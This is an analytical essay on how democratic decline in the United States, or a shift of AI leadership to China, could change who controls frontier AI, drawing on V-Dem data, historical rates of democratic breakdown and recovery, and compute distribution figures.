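# How political regime change could alter who controls advanced AI

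## How could a change of regime change who controls advanced AI?

A political regime is the set of rules by which a state's rulers gain, use and lose power. Companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but the state where a company operates can regulate it, buy from it, give it orders or take it over. Who controls advanced AI therefore depends partly on that state's regime. Most of the leading developers are American, and their closest rivals are Chinese. If the United States became an autocracy, or if Chinese developers overtook American ones, different people under different rules would decide what to do with the technology.

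People who worry that a change of regime could change who controls advanced AI disagree about how to respond. Some infer that democracies should build it sooner, while they still lead. Others think the worry is a reason to slow down, or that speed is the wrong remedy. This question is about how politics could affect control of AI, whereas much of the writing on AI and democracy is about how AI affects politics. For example, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, maps AI's effects on elections, public deliberation, government services and social cohesion.

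### Regimes and how they change

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) defines a regime as the rules essential for selecting political leaders and keeping them in power. These include informal rules, which take precedence over written ones where the two conflict. If a constitution provides for multiparty elections but army officers choose the president, the officers' practice defines the regime. For studying control of AI, the definition also has to cover how rulers use power, because a fairly elected president can still gain a great deal of control over AI companies if the courts and legislature stop constraining him.

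An election that transfers power under the existing rules is not a regime change. In November 2026, for example, American news organisations projected that the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress from the president's party (The Indian Express, *US midterm election results 2026*, 2026).

A dictator can fall without the regime changing. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) compares three cases. When assassins killed Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, took over and the regime survived. When protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, clerics set up a different autocracy. When protests drove out Tunisia's dictator in 2011, some of his former elite supporters helped move the country towards democracy. By the paper's count, about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War led to a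 change of regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy, the least common of the three outcomes. So if an autocracy led in AI and its ruler fell, it would be rash to assume that a democracy would inherit the systems.

A regime can also change while the leader stays. Djuve and her co-authors find that regimes most often end through coups d'état or transformations that incumbents guide. One such transformation is a self-coup, in which an elected president seizes powers that the rules deny him. An observer of the AI industry might notice very little on the day, because the president, the companies and the data centres would be the same as the week before.

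There is no sharp line between a change within a regime and a change to a new one. By Djuve and colleagues' criteria, lowering the voting age from 20 to 18 is too small a change to count as a new regime. They split the rule of the Pahlavi shahs in Iran at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953, while Geddes and colleagues treat the period from 1925 to 1979 as a single regime. It is therefore clearer to specify which rules will change when claiming that regime change will affect AI.

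The usual reference for types of regime is the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which collects ratings from thousands of country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses four types.

| Regime type | Elections for the executive | Constraints and freedoms | Examples in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Multiparty, free and fair | Courts and legislature constrain the executive; the law protects civil liberties | Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan |
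| Electoral democracy | Multiparty, free and fair | Adequate freedom of expression and association; weaker constraints on the executive | United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Israel |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty, but not free and fair | Too little freedom of expression and association | India, Russia, Hungary, Singapore |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections | Basic democratic freedoms absent | China, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Vietnam |

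"Autocracy" without a qualifier covers both autocratic types, so a country that holds elections can still be an autocracy. The boundaries between types are uncertain. The United States moved from liberal to electoral democracy in the 2025 data, but it is close enough to the boundary that measurement error could put it on either side.

Autocratization is a sustained move away from democracy. It can begin in a democracy, or in a country that is already autocratic when the rulers remove what is left of political competition. It doesn't always end in autocracy. Brazil and Poland both autocratized, then reversed course, and are now electoral democracies. A country can also stop autocratizing because it has settled into stable autocratic rule, which is why Nord and colleagues no longer list Russia and Türkiye as autocratizing.

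### Frontier AI, lead and control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. A police force's face-recognition network is not frontier AI because it does only one job, though it may be a powerful tool of repression. A system at the frontier this year may be well behind it next year. Developers need large amounts of compute, meaning specialised chips and data-centre capacity, to train and run frontier systems.

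A lead is the time by which one country's or company's best systems are ahead of another's. If Chinese developers will match today's best American system in eight months, the American lead is eight months, however many data centres each country has. A government does not automatically control its country's lead. American companies could be far ahead of everyone else while American officials had little say over what they built.

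"Control" here means the power to decide what an AI system is for, who may use it and when to stop it. This differs from ownership. A company may own a model that a regulator can forbid it to export and that an army uses under contract, so all three have some control. Researchers in AI safety often use "control" to mean people's ability to prevent an AI system from acting against their wishes. That is a separate matter from which people are in charge, although a rush to build AI could affect both.

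### Three routes from politics to control

The most direct route is a change of regime in the leading state. If an American president stopped obeying the courts and made future elections unfair, the country's AI companies would keep their staff, chips and models, and its lead over China might not change. But a government that voters could no longer remove would be able to set the terms on which those companies worked. The reverse could also happen if an autocracy that led in AI became a democracy.

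Control of advanced AI can also shift without any country changing its regime, if the lead passes to a state with a different one. If Chinese developers overtook American ones, for example, the most capable AI would be in a closed autocracy instead of an electoral democracy. Democratic decline may make this more likely, for instance if it drives away researchers or investors, but cheaper electricity or a better algorithm could equally cause it.

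Control of AI can also shift within a state, as companies, the legislature and the executive gain or lose power over it at each other's expense. The US Defense Department's AI strategy relies on private companies and hundreds of billions of dollars of their capital investment, as the Blavatnik School of Government notes in *The 30-Day problem*. That dependence gives the companies some bargaining power. The Democrats' victory in the House gives them the authority to issue subpoenas and begin impeachment proceedings, according to Hindustan Times in *Democrats win US House control, inch closer to Senate majority* (2026), while the president keeps his veto. The News International, in *2026 US midterms likely to reshape cybersecurity, AI policy* (2026), expects major AI legislation to need votes from both parties. It says the issues Congress may settle soon include a rule requiring suppliers to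 list the components of AI products they sell to the Defense Department.

A democracy normally divides control of advanced AI, and that division can shift a long way without a change of regime, as long as the rules stay the same. But if the executive acquired AI systems that let it ignore Congress and the courts, the regime would have changed, because the executive would no longer use power by the same rules, whatever the constitution still provided. In an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson, an analyst of how societies might govern very advanced AI, warns that frontier systems could concentrate political, corporate and military power to an unprecedented degree.

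### The argument for building AI sooner

The elements of this argument come from two separate debates. In 2021 people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, discussed whether democracy would survive in the long run, given that most states in history have been dictatorships and that automation might weaken ordinary people's bargaining power. They left open what anyone should do about it. In 2024 a widely read call for the United States and its democratic allies to keep a healthy lead in AI supplied the urgency, though with a foreign autocracy in mind more than decline at home. Put together, the argument runs:

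1. Democracy is likely to go on declining.
2. That decline would change who controls frontier AI.
3. Control by a democracy is better than control by an autocracy.
4. Faster development would bring the decisive systems before the change.
5. This gain outweighs the cost of haste.

Therefore democracies should develop advanced AI faster than they otherwise would.

"Decisive" here describes systems so capable that whoever controls them when they arrive gains a large and lasting advantage over everyone else. In the extreme case, the result is lock-in, where whoever holds power can keep it indefinitely.

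The first two premises have to be about the same places. Democracy could decline in forty countries without affecting frontier AI if none of them had a leading developer or supplied one with anything it needed, while decline in the United States alone could be enough. A worldwide average of democracy therefore cannot show on its own that democratic decline would affect frontier AI. Someone who fears that China will overtake America may not need the premise about democratic decline.

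Now grant the first three premises in full. Democracy is declining, the decline will put frontier AI into other hands, and those hands will be worse. It still does not follow that anyone should hurry, because so far nothing connects speed to the outcome. Let *A* be the year in which decisive systems would arrive at the normal pace, *d* the number of years that haste would save, and *C* the year in which control would change. Haste moves the arrival from after the change to before it only if

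*A* − *d* < *C* < *A*.

Suppose decisive systems would arrive in 2034, or in 2032 with a crash programme. If control would change in 2033, the programme gets them built before the change. If control would change in 2030, they arrive too late either way, and the programme only gives them to the new rulers two years sooner. If control would change in 2045, the democracy would have them first without hurrying. The first three premises are true in all three cases, but speed helps only in the first.

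A democracy that builds decisive AI systems before a change of regime also has to keep control of them. Suppose an elected government has such systems by 2032 and the regime changes in 2033 anyway. The new rulers take over the data centres, the models and probably many of the engineers. Building before the change helps only if a year of democratic control prevents the change or limits what a later government can do with the systems. When the danger is a foreign rival, the size of the lead matters as well as the date. If Chinese developers copy whatever American developers discover, faster work in America brings both countries to decisive systems sooner and leaves the gap between them about the same.

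The argument for haste can also fail because the risks it adds may outweigh the benefit. Suppose haste raises the chance of democratic control by five percentage points but, by reducing testing, adds three points to the chance of a catastrophe in which nobody controls the systems. Whether haste is worthwhile then depends on how much worse the catastrophe would be than autocratic control, so someone convinced that autocratic control would be terrible could still oppose haste.

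The first three premises support only the weaker claim that there is something here to protect. Speed is one possible way to protect it. Others include stronger courts and legislatures, better security against model theft, and legal limits on what any executive may do with AI. The same premises can even favour delay. If the leading state has begun to lose its constraints on the executive, and if more time would let its citizens restore them, a crash programme would give the decisive systems to the government that people were worried about.

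## How far has democracy declined, and is the decline likely to continue?

The argument for haste assumes that democracy is likely to keep declining. Democracy has declined according to V-Dem's figures, but the size of the decline depends heavily on whether one counts countries or people. It is harder to say whether the decline will continue. The prospects of the United States and China matter much more for control of AI than any world average, and the two countries need separate estimates.

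### How V-Dem scores a country

Nobody can measure democracy directly, so V-Dem asks experts about its parts, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media and whether the legislature would investigate an executive that broke the law. Experts answer most of these questions on a scale from 0 to 4. According to Nord and colleagues, more than 4,200 experts take part, and 61 percent of them are natives or residents of the main country they rate.

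A strict expert may give a 2 where a lenient one gives a 3. V-Dem therefore runs the answers through a statistical model that estimates how strict and how consistent each expert is. Some experts also rate other countries, or short descriptions of imaginary ones, so that experts can be compared with one another. The model produces a best estimate for each question, with a margin of error.

V-Dem then combines the estimates into two indices that run from 0 to 1. The electoral index, *E*, covers the quality of elections, the right to vote, whether elected officials really hold power, and freedom of expression and association. The liberal index, *L*, covers the limits that courts and the legislature place on the executive, along with civil liberties and equality before the law. The Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) puts the two together:

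LDI = 0.25 × *E*^1.585 + 0.25 × *L* + 0.5 × *E*^1.585 × *L*

The last term multiplies the electoral and liberal indices, so a country needs to do well on both to get a high LDI. Singapore's liberal index for 2025 was 0.77, slightly above America's 0.75, but its electoral index was only 0.43, compared with 0.74 for America, so its LDI was 0.36 and America's was 0.57.

The four regime classes come from *Regimes of the World*, a scheme Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg published in 2018. An electoral democracy needs an electoral index above 0.5 and elections that experts rate as multiparty and reasonably free and fair. A liberal democracy also needs a liberal index above 0.8 and good ratings for access to justice and transparent laws. Two countries on opposite sides of a threshold may hardly differ.

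V-Dem uses another rule to decide which countries are autocratizing. Our World in Data's *Democracy* explains that a spell of autocratization starts when the electoral index drops by 0.01 and lasts until the index rises or stays flat for four years. The spell counts only if the total drop reaches 0.1. The United States' score fell by slightly less than that between 2015 and 2020, so V-Dem did not list the country as autocratizing then.

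### The world in 2025

| Regime type | Countries, 2025 | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 31 | 7% |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | 19% |
| Electoral autocracy | 57 | 46% |
| Closed autocracy | 35 | 28% |

The world has 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, though measurement error means the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Zambia became autocracies in 2025, while Guyana, Mongolia and Nigeria became democracies, according to Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels*. All six are close enough to the line between democracy and autocracy that their change in category could be a measurement error.

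The number of democracies has fallen slowly, from a peak of 95 in 2016 to 87. The number of liberal democracies has fallen more, from 45 in 2009 to 31. Over the same period, the number of electoral democracies rose from 46 to 56, mostly because liberal democracies lost their checks on the executive. The number of closed autocracies has risen from 22 in 2019 to 35.

Nord and colleagues count 44 countries as autocratizing in 2025, and 41 percent of the world's people live in them. They count 18 as democratizing, home to 5 percent of the world's people. In 2005, 12 countries were autocratizing and 27 were democratizing.

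The number of countries autocratizing peaked at 50 in 2021, but there are good reasons to doubt that the wave has begun to pass. In V-Dem's latest update, eleven countries left the list and ten joined it. Only four of those that left (Gabon, Lebanon, Mauritius and South Korea) had clearly improved. Most of the others had stopped getting worse without getting much better. Counts for recent years also tend to be revised upward, because V-Dem lists a country only once its decline has reached 0.1, then backdates the listing to when the decline began.

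### Countries or people?

The average LDI, counting every country equally, has fallen about 10 percent from its 2012 peak of 0.41, returning to its 1995 level. The population-weighted average has fallen 30 percent from its 2003 peak of 0.39, returning to its 1978 level. The GDP-weighted average has fallen even further.

Nord and colleagues prefer to weight by population because democracy is about how people are ruled, and an advance in the Seychelles does not make up for a decline in India. Weighting by population is reasonable for measuring how many people enjoy democratic rights, but it is less helpful for predicting what will happen to a particular democracy, since each country's institutions are a separate case and a few very large countries can dominate the average.

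The share of the world's people living in autocracies depends heavily on how India is classified. V-Dem classifies it as an electoral autocracy from 2017. According to Our World in Data, other datasets also show India becoming less democratic, but still count it as a democracy. India has almost 1.5 billion people, or about 18 percent of the world's population. Counting it as a democracy would reduce the number of autocracies only from 92 to 91, but would cut the share of people living in them from 74 percent to about 56 percent. That share was 50 percent in 2005, so India accounts for around three-quarters of the rise.

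V-Dem may be right about India, which scores 0.38 on its electoral index, well below the threshold for a democracy, and has been declining since 2009. But the 74 percent figure largely reflects a judgement about that one country, so it is weak evidence that democracy is collapsing everywhere. India also does not lead in frontier AI.

### Do the experts exaggerate?

Other organisations that rate democracy also report a decline. Freedom House, an American advocacy group whose analysts score political rights and civil liberties, counted 60 countries getting worse and 34 improving in *Freedom in the World 2025*, and reported a nineteenth consecutive year of decline. The Economist Intelligence Unit's *Democracy Index 2024* put the world average at 5.17 out of 10, the lowest since the index began in 2006. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body, found in *The Global State of Democracy 2025*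 that 94 countries had declined on at least one measure over five years.

These ratings are less independent than they look, because International IDEA builds its indices partly from V-Dem's data and all four organisations rely heavily on the judgement of people who read much the same news and research. The organisations also disagree about how democratic some countries are. The Economist Intelligence Unit rates India a "flawed democracy", and it put the United States in the same class in 2016, nine years before V-Dem downgraded the country.

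Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for the decline in facts that require little expert judgement, such as how often governing parties lose elections, whether leaders get round term limits, and how many journalists governments imprison. These indicators showed little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. Expert ratings may have fallen because experts who keep reading that democracy is in crisis now score the same conduct more harshly. It is also possible that leaders now undermine democracy in subtler ways that simple counts miss. Little and Meng did not claim to have ruled out a real decline, but they argued that the evidence for one was weaker than most people supposed.

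Knutsen, Marquardt, Seim and colleagues (2024), who work with V-Dem, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that countable facts cover only part of democracy and have biases of their own, and that there was little evidence of experts becoming generally harsher. The point about coverage is strong, because a simple count doesn't distinguish a government that wins 54 percent of the vote fairly from one that wins 54 percent after taking over the television stations.

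Knutsen has also criticised how V-Dem's institute presents the same data, in a commentary written with three of V-Dem's four other principal investigators and published in Nord and colleagues' report. The four stand by the data but find some conclusions about the extent of the decline "overstated and lacking in nuance". They call the lines between regime classes arbitrary and prefer to weight every country equally. With equal weighting, the average LDI fell from 0.374 in 2024 to 0.372 in 2025. The change was not statistically significant in 175 of 179 countries.

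The four researchers then split the electoral index into its parts. In countries that still hold elections, the average quality of those elections has barely changed over the past decade, which helps to explain why Little and Meng found that election results look normal. The decline started with freedom of expression and association, where measurement depends most on judgement. More recently, takeovers in Mali, Chad, Burkina Faso, Niger, Myanmar and Afghanistan have reduced the share of countries governed by elected officials, and a change in experts' mood cannot explain that drop.

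Democracy has declined and many people have lost rights, but the typical country has changed less than the headlines suggest. Neither side of the dispute thinks the American result for 2025 is statistical noise, and the four researchers call it "the big story" of the year.

### The United States

America's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, the country's largest one-year drop in data going back to 1789. Only six countries have had a larger one-year drop since 2000, five of them through military coups and the sixth, Tunisia, through a self-coup. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán took about four years to cause a comparable decline.

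The United States also fell from 20th to 51st in the world, but the drop in rank exaggerates the decline because countries in the middle of the table have similar scores. The margin of error on the US score (a standard deviation of 0.054) spans ranks from about 42nd to about 61st.

| Component of the index | 2023 or 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 | 0.61 | −29% |
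| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 | −22% |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 | −13% |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 | 0.84 | −7% |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 | −3% |
| Clean elections | – | – | Not re-scored |
| Right to vote; elected officials | – | – | None |

America's election scores held up partly because V-Dem re-scores most election questions only in years with a national election, so the 2025 figure reflects the 2024 vote. Even so, the formula for the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) implies that the electoral index accounts for about half of the fall in America's LDI score, because the electoral index also includes freedom of expression.

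One reason to accept V-Dem's judgement is that much of it concerns events that plainly happened. Nord and colleagues note that President Donald Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. His administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had approved, and he dismissed inspectors general, the officials who audit government departments, at 17 or more agencies. Experts' rating of congressional oversight fell from 3.2 out of 4 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025. The reluctance of a Congress run by the president's own party to investigate him does not seem to fully explain this weakness. One party has held the presidency and both chambers many times in the past century, yet V-Dem's score for legislative constraints is now the lowest in over 100 years.

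There are also reasons for caution. About 77 percent of V-Dem's experts have doctorates, and many are academics. Universities were among the administration's targets, so the American experts were rating a government in conflict with their own profession. This doesn't make them wrong, but it might shift their standards, and a model that compares experts with each other can't easily correct for a shift they all share. Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it seems. Nord and colleagues cite a tracker with 2,651 entries, but it counts the president's statements as well as his actions.

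The evidence from the courts is harder to interpret. The Supreme Court ruled against the president's tariffs in early 2026. He insulted the justices, then imposed a new 10 percent tariff under a different law. This could be evasion, or he could have accepted the ruling and looked for another legal route. The moderate fall in V-Dem's measure of judicial constraints seems about right for a president who loses in court quite often and does not always comply.

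On balance, the direction of V-Dem's result is well supported, but its exact size is less certain. The classification of the United States is also less certain, because the country is very close to the line between liberal and electoral democracy. It is a long way from being classified as an electoral autocracy, which would require its electoral index to fall from 0.74 to below 0.5, or experts to judge a national election unfree or unfair.

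### What the 2026 midterms add

The Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress matters because it showed that voters could take Congress from the president's party despite real grounds for worry about the vote. The Justice Department had sued 24 states for their voter records. The president had tried by executive order to change the rules on registration and postal voting without Congress, though courts blocked much of the order. Around 40 percent of the country's election officials had left their jobs since 2020.

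Legislative constraints, the component that fell most, will probably also rise once the new members take their seats in January 2027, because a Congress controlled by the opposition has strong reasons to investigate the executive. A large rise would suggest that much of the 2025 fall came from party loyalty, which elections can change quickly.

An opposition victory does not prove that a country is a democracy. V-Dem classified Zambia as an electoral autocracy when the opposition won the presidency there in 2021, and Mauritius as one just before its government changed in 2024. V-Dem's experts will re-score American elections for 2026, and they may mark them down for intimidation or interference even though the president's party lost. The midterms also did not test whether a president would hand over his own office, which will be tested after the November 2028 election.

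### How often do rich democracies break down?

Until recently, no rich democracy had collapsed. *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) covers 135 countries from 1950 to 1990. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years with incomes per person above $6,055 in 1985 dollars, or around $18,000 in today's money, and none collapsed. Of the 69 democracies below that line, 39 collapsed.

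Even with no failures in 736 years, the risk could still be as high as about 0.4 percent a year. By a standard rule of thumb, if an event has never happened in *n* trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its chance per trial is below 3/*n*.

Later work reached similar conclusions. *How Great Is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman, 2023) estimates from the historical record how the risk to democracy varies with a country's income and its experience of democracy. It finds that recent backsliding was not unusual for the kinds of country involved, and that the risk of breakdown in the United States was very low. *Why Democracies Survive* (Brownlee and Miao, 2022) argues that rich and long-established democracies may backslide but rarely collapse.

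There are two problems with applying this to America now. Hungary was a member of the European Union and well above Przeworski and Limongi's income line when V-Dem reclassified it as an autocracy in 2018, so wealth does not guarantee that a democracy will survive. And most of those 736 years come from countries where democracy was stable, which is little reassurance for the United States in the middle of a steep decline.

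Nord and colleagues conclude, much more grimly, that democracies that begin to autocratize are more likely to break down than to survive. Of the 44 countries now autocratizing, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those (54 percent) have already become autocracies. The 54 percent figure overstates the danger because it excludes countries that have recovered and mixes old democracies with very new ones. In ten of the 15 breakdowns, the decline seems to have followed soon after an earlier period of democratization. Among democracies that had been stable beforehand, as the United States had, about five in 14 have broken down.

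These figures are shares of countries, and comparing them with the date when advanced AI might arrive requires a yearly rate. Of the ten previously stable countries with the largest declines in the report, nine started as democracies, and the report's dates allow a rough calculation of that rate.

| Country | Last year before decline | Outcome by 2025 | Years in decline as a democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
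| India | 2008 | Autocracy from 2017 | 9 |
| Hungary | 2009 | Autocracy from 2018 | 9 |
| Serbia | 2009 | Autocracy from 2014 | 5 |
| Mexico | 2019 | Autocracy from 2024 | 5 |
| Greece | 2019 | Democracy | 6 |
| Peru | 2020 | Democracy | 5 |
| Slovakia | 2022 | Democracy | 3 |
| Argentina | 2023 | Democracy | 2 |
| United States | 2023 | Democracy | 2 |

Four breakdowns in 46 years is a rate of almost 9 percent a year. Poland and Brazil also declined steeply, for a combined total of about 13 years, but recovered while they were still democracies. Including them lowers the rate to about 7 percent.

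### How often do countries recover?

V-Dem calls it a U-turn when a country stops autocratizing and starts to democratize within five years. *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (Nord et al., 2025) found that 52 percent of all autocratization episodes since 1900 became U-turns, as did 73 percent of those in the last 30 years. It also found that 90 percent of U-turns restored the earlier level of democracy or improved on it.

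The recovery rate of around 70 percent and the breakdown rate of 54 percent are compatible because they measure different things, and many countries count toward both. Bolivia's democracy broke down in 2019 and was back by 2021, so it counts as both a breakdown and a U-turn. The recovery rate also includes autocracies that became harsher and then eased off. It therefore does not mean that a declining democracy has a 70 percent chance of avoiding autocracy.

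Democracies usually begin to recover after an election. Poland's recovery followed the defeat of the Law and Justice party in 2023, and Brazil's followed the defeat of Jair Bolsonaro in 2022. Nord and colleagues say that most recoveries come around the end of the first electoral cycle, and that they depend on courts and legislatures that still function, a united opposition and sustained peaceful protest. The United States has most of these. Protests drew about seven million people in October 2025, and the opposition now has a majority in Congress.

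Recoveries can also fail or remain incomplete. Zambia restored democracy in 2022 but was an autocracy again by 2025. Poland's democracy score is still below its 2015 level because the new government has found some of its predecessor's changes hard to undo.

The yearly rate implied by the 70 percent depends on how long the recoveries took. It is about 11 percent if they were spread over ten years and about 18 percent if over six. As a check, four of the 45 countries (9 percent) on V-Dem's previous list of autocratizers had clearly improved by the latest update.

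Recovery after a breakdown looks slower. By the end of 2025, Hungary, Serbia, India and Mexico had spent a combined 27 years as autocracies, and none had returned to democracy. Bolivia and Mauritius each took about two years to recover, and Zambia took nine. That is three recoveries in 40 combined years of autocracy, or 7 to 8 percent a year, but these seven countries were chosen because they are well known and are not a proper sample.

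### Could China liberalise?

V-Dem gives China a Liberal Democracy Index score of 0.04 and ranks it 171st out of 179 countries. China is not among the 18 countries that are democratizing, or the three that Nord and colleagues consider close to joining them. The 18 are also a poor guide to what might happen in China, because none is a one-party communist state and the eight that are not recovering from a recent decline in democracy have only about 40 million people in total.

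The traditional reason to expect autocracies to democratize is that countries become more democratic as they grow richer. South Korea and Taiwan were both dictatorships in 1980 and are both liberal democracies today. Przeworski and Limongi argued that wealth helps a democracy survive but does little to bring one about. Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, found that development also makes a transition more likely. If Boix and Stokes are right, China's growth should make democratization there somewhat more likely, although Singapore and the Gulf monarchies show that a state can become very rich without democratizing.

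China's Communist Party has ruled since 1949. The rule of thumb, applied to those 76 years, puts the yearly chance of a transition below about 4 percent, and a figure near 1 percent seems more likely. If party rule collapsed, democracy might not follow, as it did not after Iran's revolution.

### A yearly chance of breakdown and of recovery

The commentary in V-Dem's report, written by four principal investigators, makes no forecast. It says they do not know whether American elections will stay free and fair, and it warns against reading too much into current trends. But any argument about whether to hurry AI because of democratic decline relies on a forecast, and it is better to state that forecast than to leave it implied.

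A reasonable range for the chance that the United States becomes an autocracy, by V-Dem's definition, is 1 to 7 percent a year. The top of the range is the rate among countries in steep decline. The bottom is above the 0.4 percent ceiling for rich democracies because most of those countries were not in decline. About 3 percent is a sensible middle value, since the United States is richer than nearly all the countries that became autocracies and had been a democracy for longer, and the opposition has just won an election. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance over ten years would be about 10 percent at the low end, 26 percent in the middle and 52 percent at the top.

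The United States has a roughly 9 to 18 percent chance each year of starting a lasting recovery, compared with a 3 percent risk of becoming an autocracy. Its decline is therefore more likely to end in recovery than in autocracy, which makes the first premise of the argument for haste weaker for America than the trend of the last two years suggests. The 3 percent risk is still too high to dismiss, because the country has most of the leading AI developers.

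These rates vary over time. The danger is greatest around US presidential elections, when a government can lose office and may refuse to leave. Much of the risk for the next few years therefore falls between late 2028 and early 2029. China's chance of a transition to democracy is probably between 0.5 and 2 percent a year, but that estimate is based on less evidence than any of the American figures.

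## Is the capacity to build frontier AI moving towards autocracies?

The world economy has been shifting towards less democratic countries for about 25 years, but the capacity to build frontier AI has not followed so far. Most of the world's new AI compute goes to the United States, and the American share is rising. The future of American democracy therefore matters more for control of AI than how fast China grows.

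### Democracy weighted by economic output

Governments can turn economic output into armies, foreign aid and research budgets, so the share of output in democracies is a rough guide to how much power democracies have. In an informal analysis, one researcher used the Polity project's ratings to sort countries into democracies, autocracies and a mixed group, then added up each group's GDP from 1980 onwards using International Monetary Fund figures at market exchange rates. Democracies had a much larger share of the world's income than of its people. Their share of income grew until about 2000 and then fell, largely because China's economy grew. The analysis was not formally reviewed and covers only 38 years. It also puts each country wholly in one group, so it misses democratic decline in a country that remains a democracy.

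V-Dem's series avoids that problem by using scores. It weights each country's Liberal Democracy Index by its share of world GDP. The weighted average peaked at 0.60 in 2000 and has since fallen by more than 36 percent, to about 0.38. Nord and colleagues attribute the sharp drop between 2024 and 2025 to the United States.

*Will the Shifting Economic Power Balance Topple Democracy?*, an article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, presents a third series. It adjusts GDP for price differences between countries, which gives China more weight. It also replaces the Liberal Democracy Index with V-Dem's measure of how far voters, courts, legislatures, journalists and civic groups can hold a government to account. The series has fallen since 1999, and by 2022 it was back to its level of the late 1970s. The total fall was 65 percent. It was still 40 percent with China and the United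 States left out, so the article concludes that the decline is widespread.

Those two percentages mean less than they seem to, because they depend on where the accountability scale sets zero. The scale sets it at the average country, not at "no accountability". A fall from 1.0 to 0.35 is 65 percent, but if every score were one point higher, the same fall would be from 2.0 to 1.35, or about 33 percent. The direction of the series is sound, and it agrees with the other two.

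### Falling scores and shifting shares

GDP-weighted democracy can fall because countries become less democratic or because autocracies grow faster than democracies. To separate the two, write *s* for a country's share of world output and *d* for its democracy score. The weighted average is

*D* = Σ *s* × *d*,

where Σ means adding up over all countries. The change in *D* between two dates then splits exactly into two parts:

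change in *D* = Σ (average *s* × change in *d*) + Σ (average *d* × change in *s*).

Each average is the midpoint of the values at the two dates. The first sum is the score effect and the second is the share effect. The example below uses an invented world with two countries.

| | Share before | Share after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
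| Country B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

*D* starts at 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.61 and ends at 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.38, a fall of 0.23.

Country A's score fell by 0.25 and its average share was 0.65, so the score effect is 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.1625. Country B's score did not change, so it contributes nothing to this effect. A lost 0.10 of world output at an average score of 0.725, which subtracts 0.0725, and B gained 0.10 at a score of 0.05, which adds 0.005. The share effect is therefore 0.0725 − 0.005 = 0.0675. The two effects add up to 0.23, and falling scores account for about 70 percent of the total.

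The midpoints matter because A shrank and became less democratic at the same time. With the starting values throughout, the two effects would be 0.175 and 0.08, which add up to 0.025 more than the fall in *D*.

The score effect and the share effect call for different remedies. If country A's own score has fallen, repairing its courts, legislature and elections would help. Its researchers and factories have not moved, and faster growth would only give a less democratic government more to work with. If B is catching up, A would need more investment, closer work with its allies, or limits on what it sells to B, because better courts in A will not slow B down. Anyone who cites a fall in *D* as a reason to race against a foreign rival has to show that the fall came from a change in shares.

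Based on rough real-world figures, both effects seem to matter. At market exchange rates, China's share of world output has risen from under 4 percent in 2000 to about 17 percent. If those 13 points came from countries with an average democracy score of 0.75, China's growth lowered the GDP-weighted average by about 0.09, or two-fifths of the total fall. The United States produces about 26 percent of world output, so the 0.18 drop in its score lowered the average by almost 0.05 in a single year. Adjusting for price differences between countries would make China's contribution larger and the United States' smaller.

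### Where the compute is

GDP covers haircuts and houses as well as data centres. Compute is closer to what frontier developers need, and it is far more concentrated.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share has risen from 60–63 percent in 2022–2024 to about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch's yearly figures, reproduced in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, but they were weaker.

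Individual sites differ just as much. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia, the dominant American designer, began shipping in 2022, and has become the usual unit for counting compute. Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

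The figures for China are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese numbers as lower bounds, because coverage is thin and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* made one estimate by counting chips and another by working back from what Chinese models need. Both gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though ChinaTalk is confident of that figure only to within an order of magnitude. Its number is higher than Epoch's partly because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It would be about 16 percent of the 17.1 million worldwide in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which would still leave China a long way behind, although the two counts may refer to different dates.

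### Chips, power, people and money

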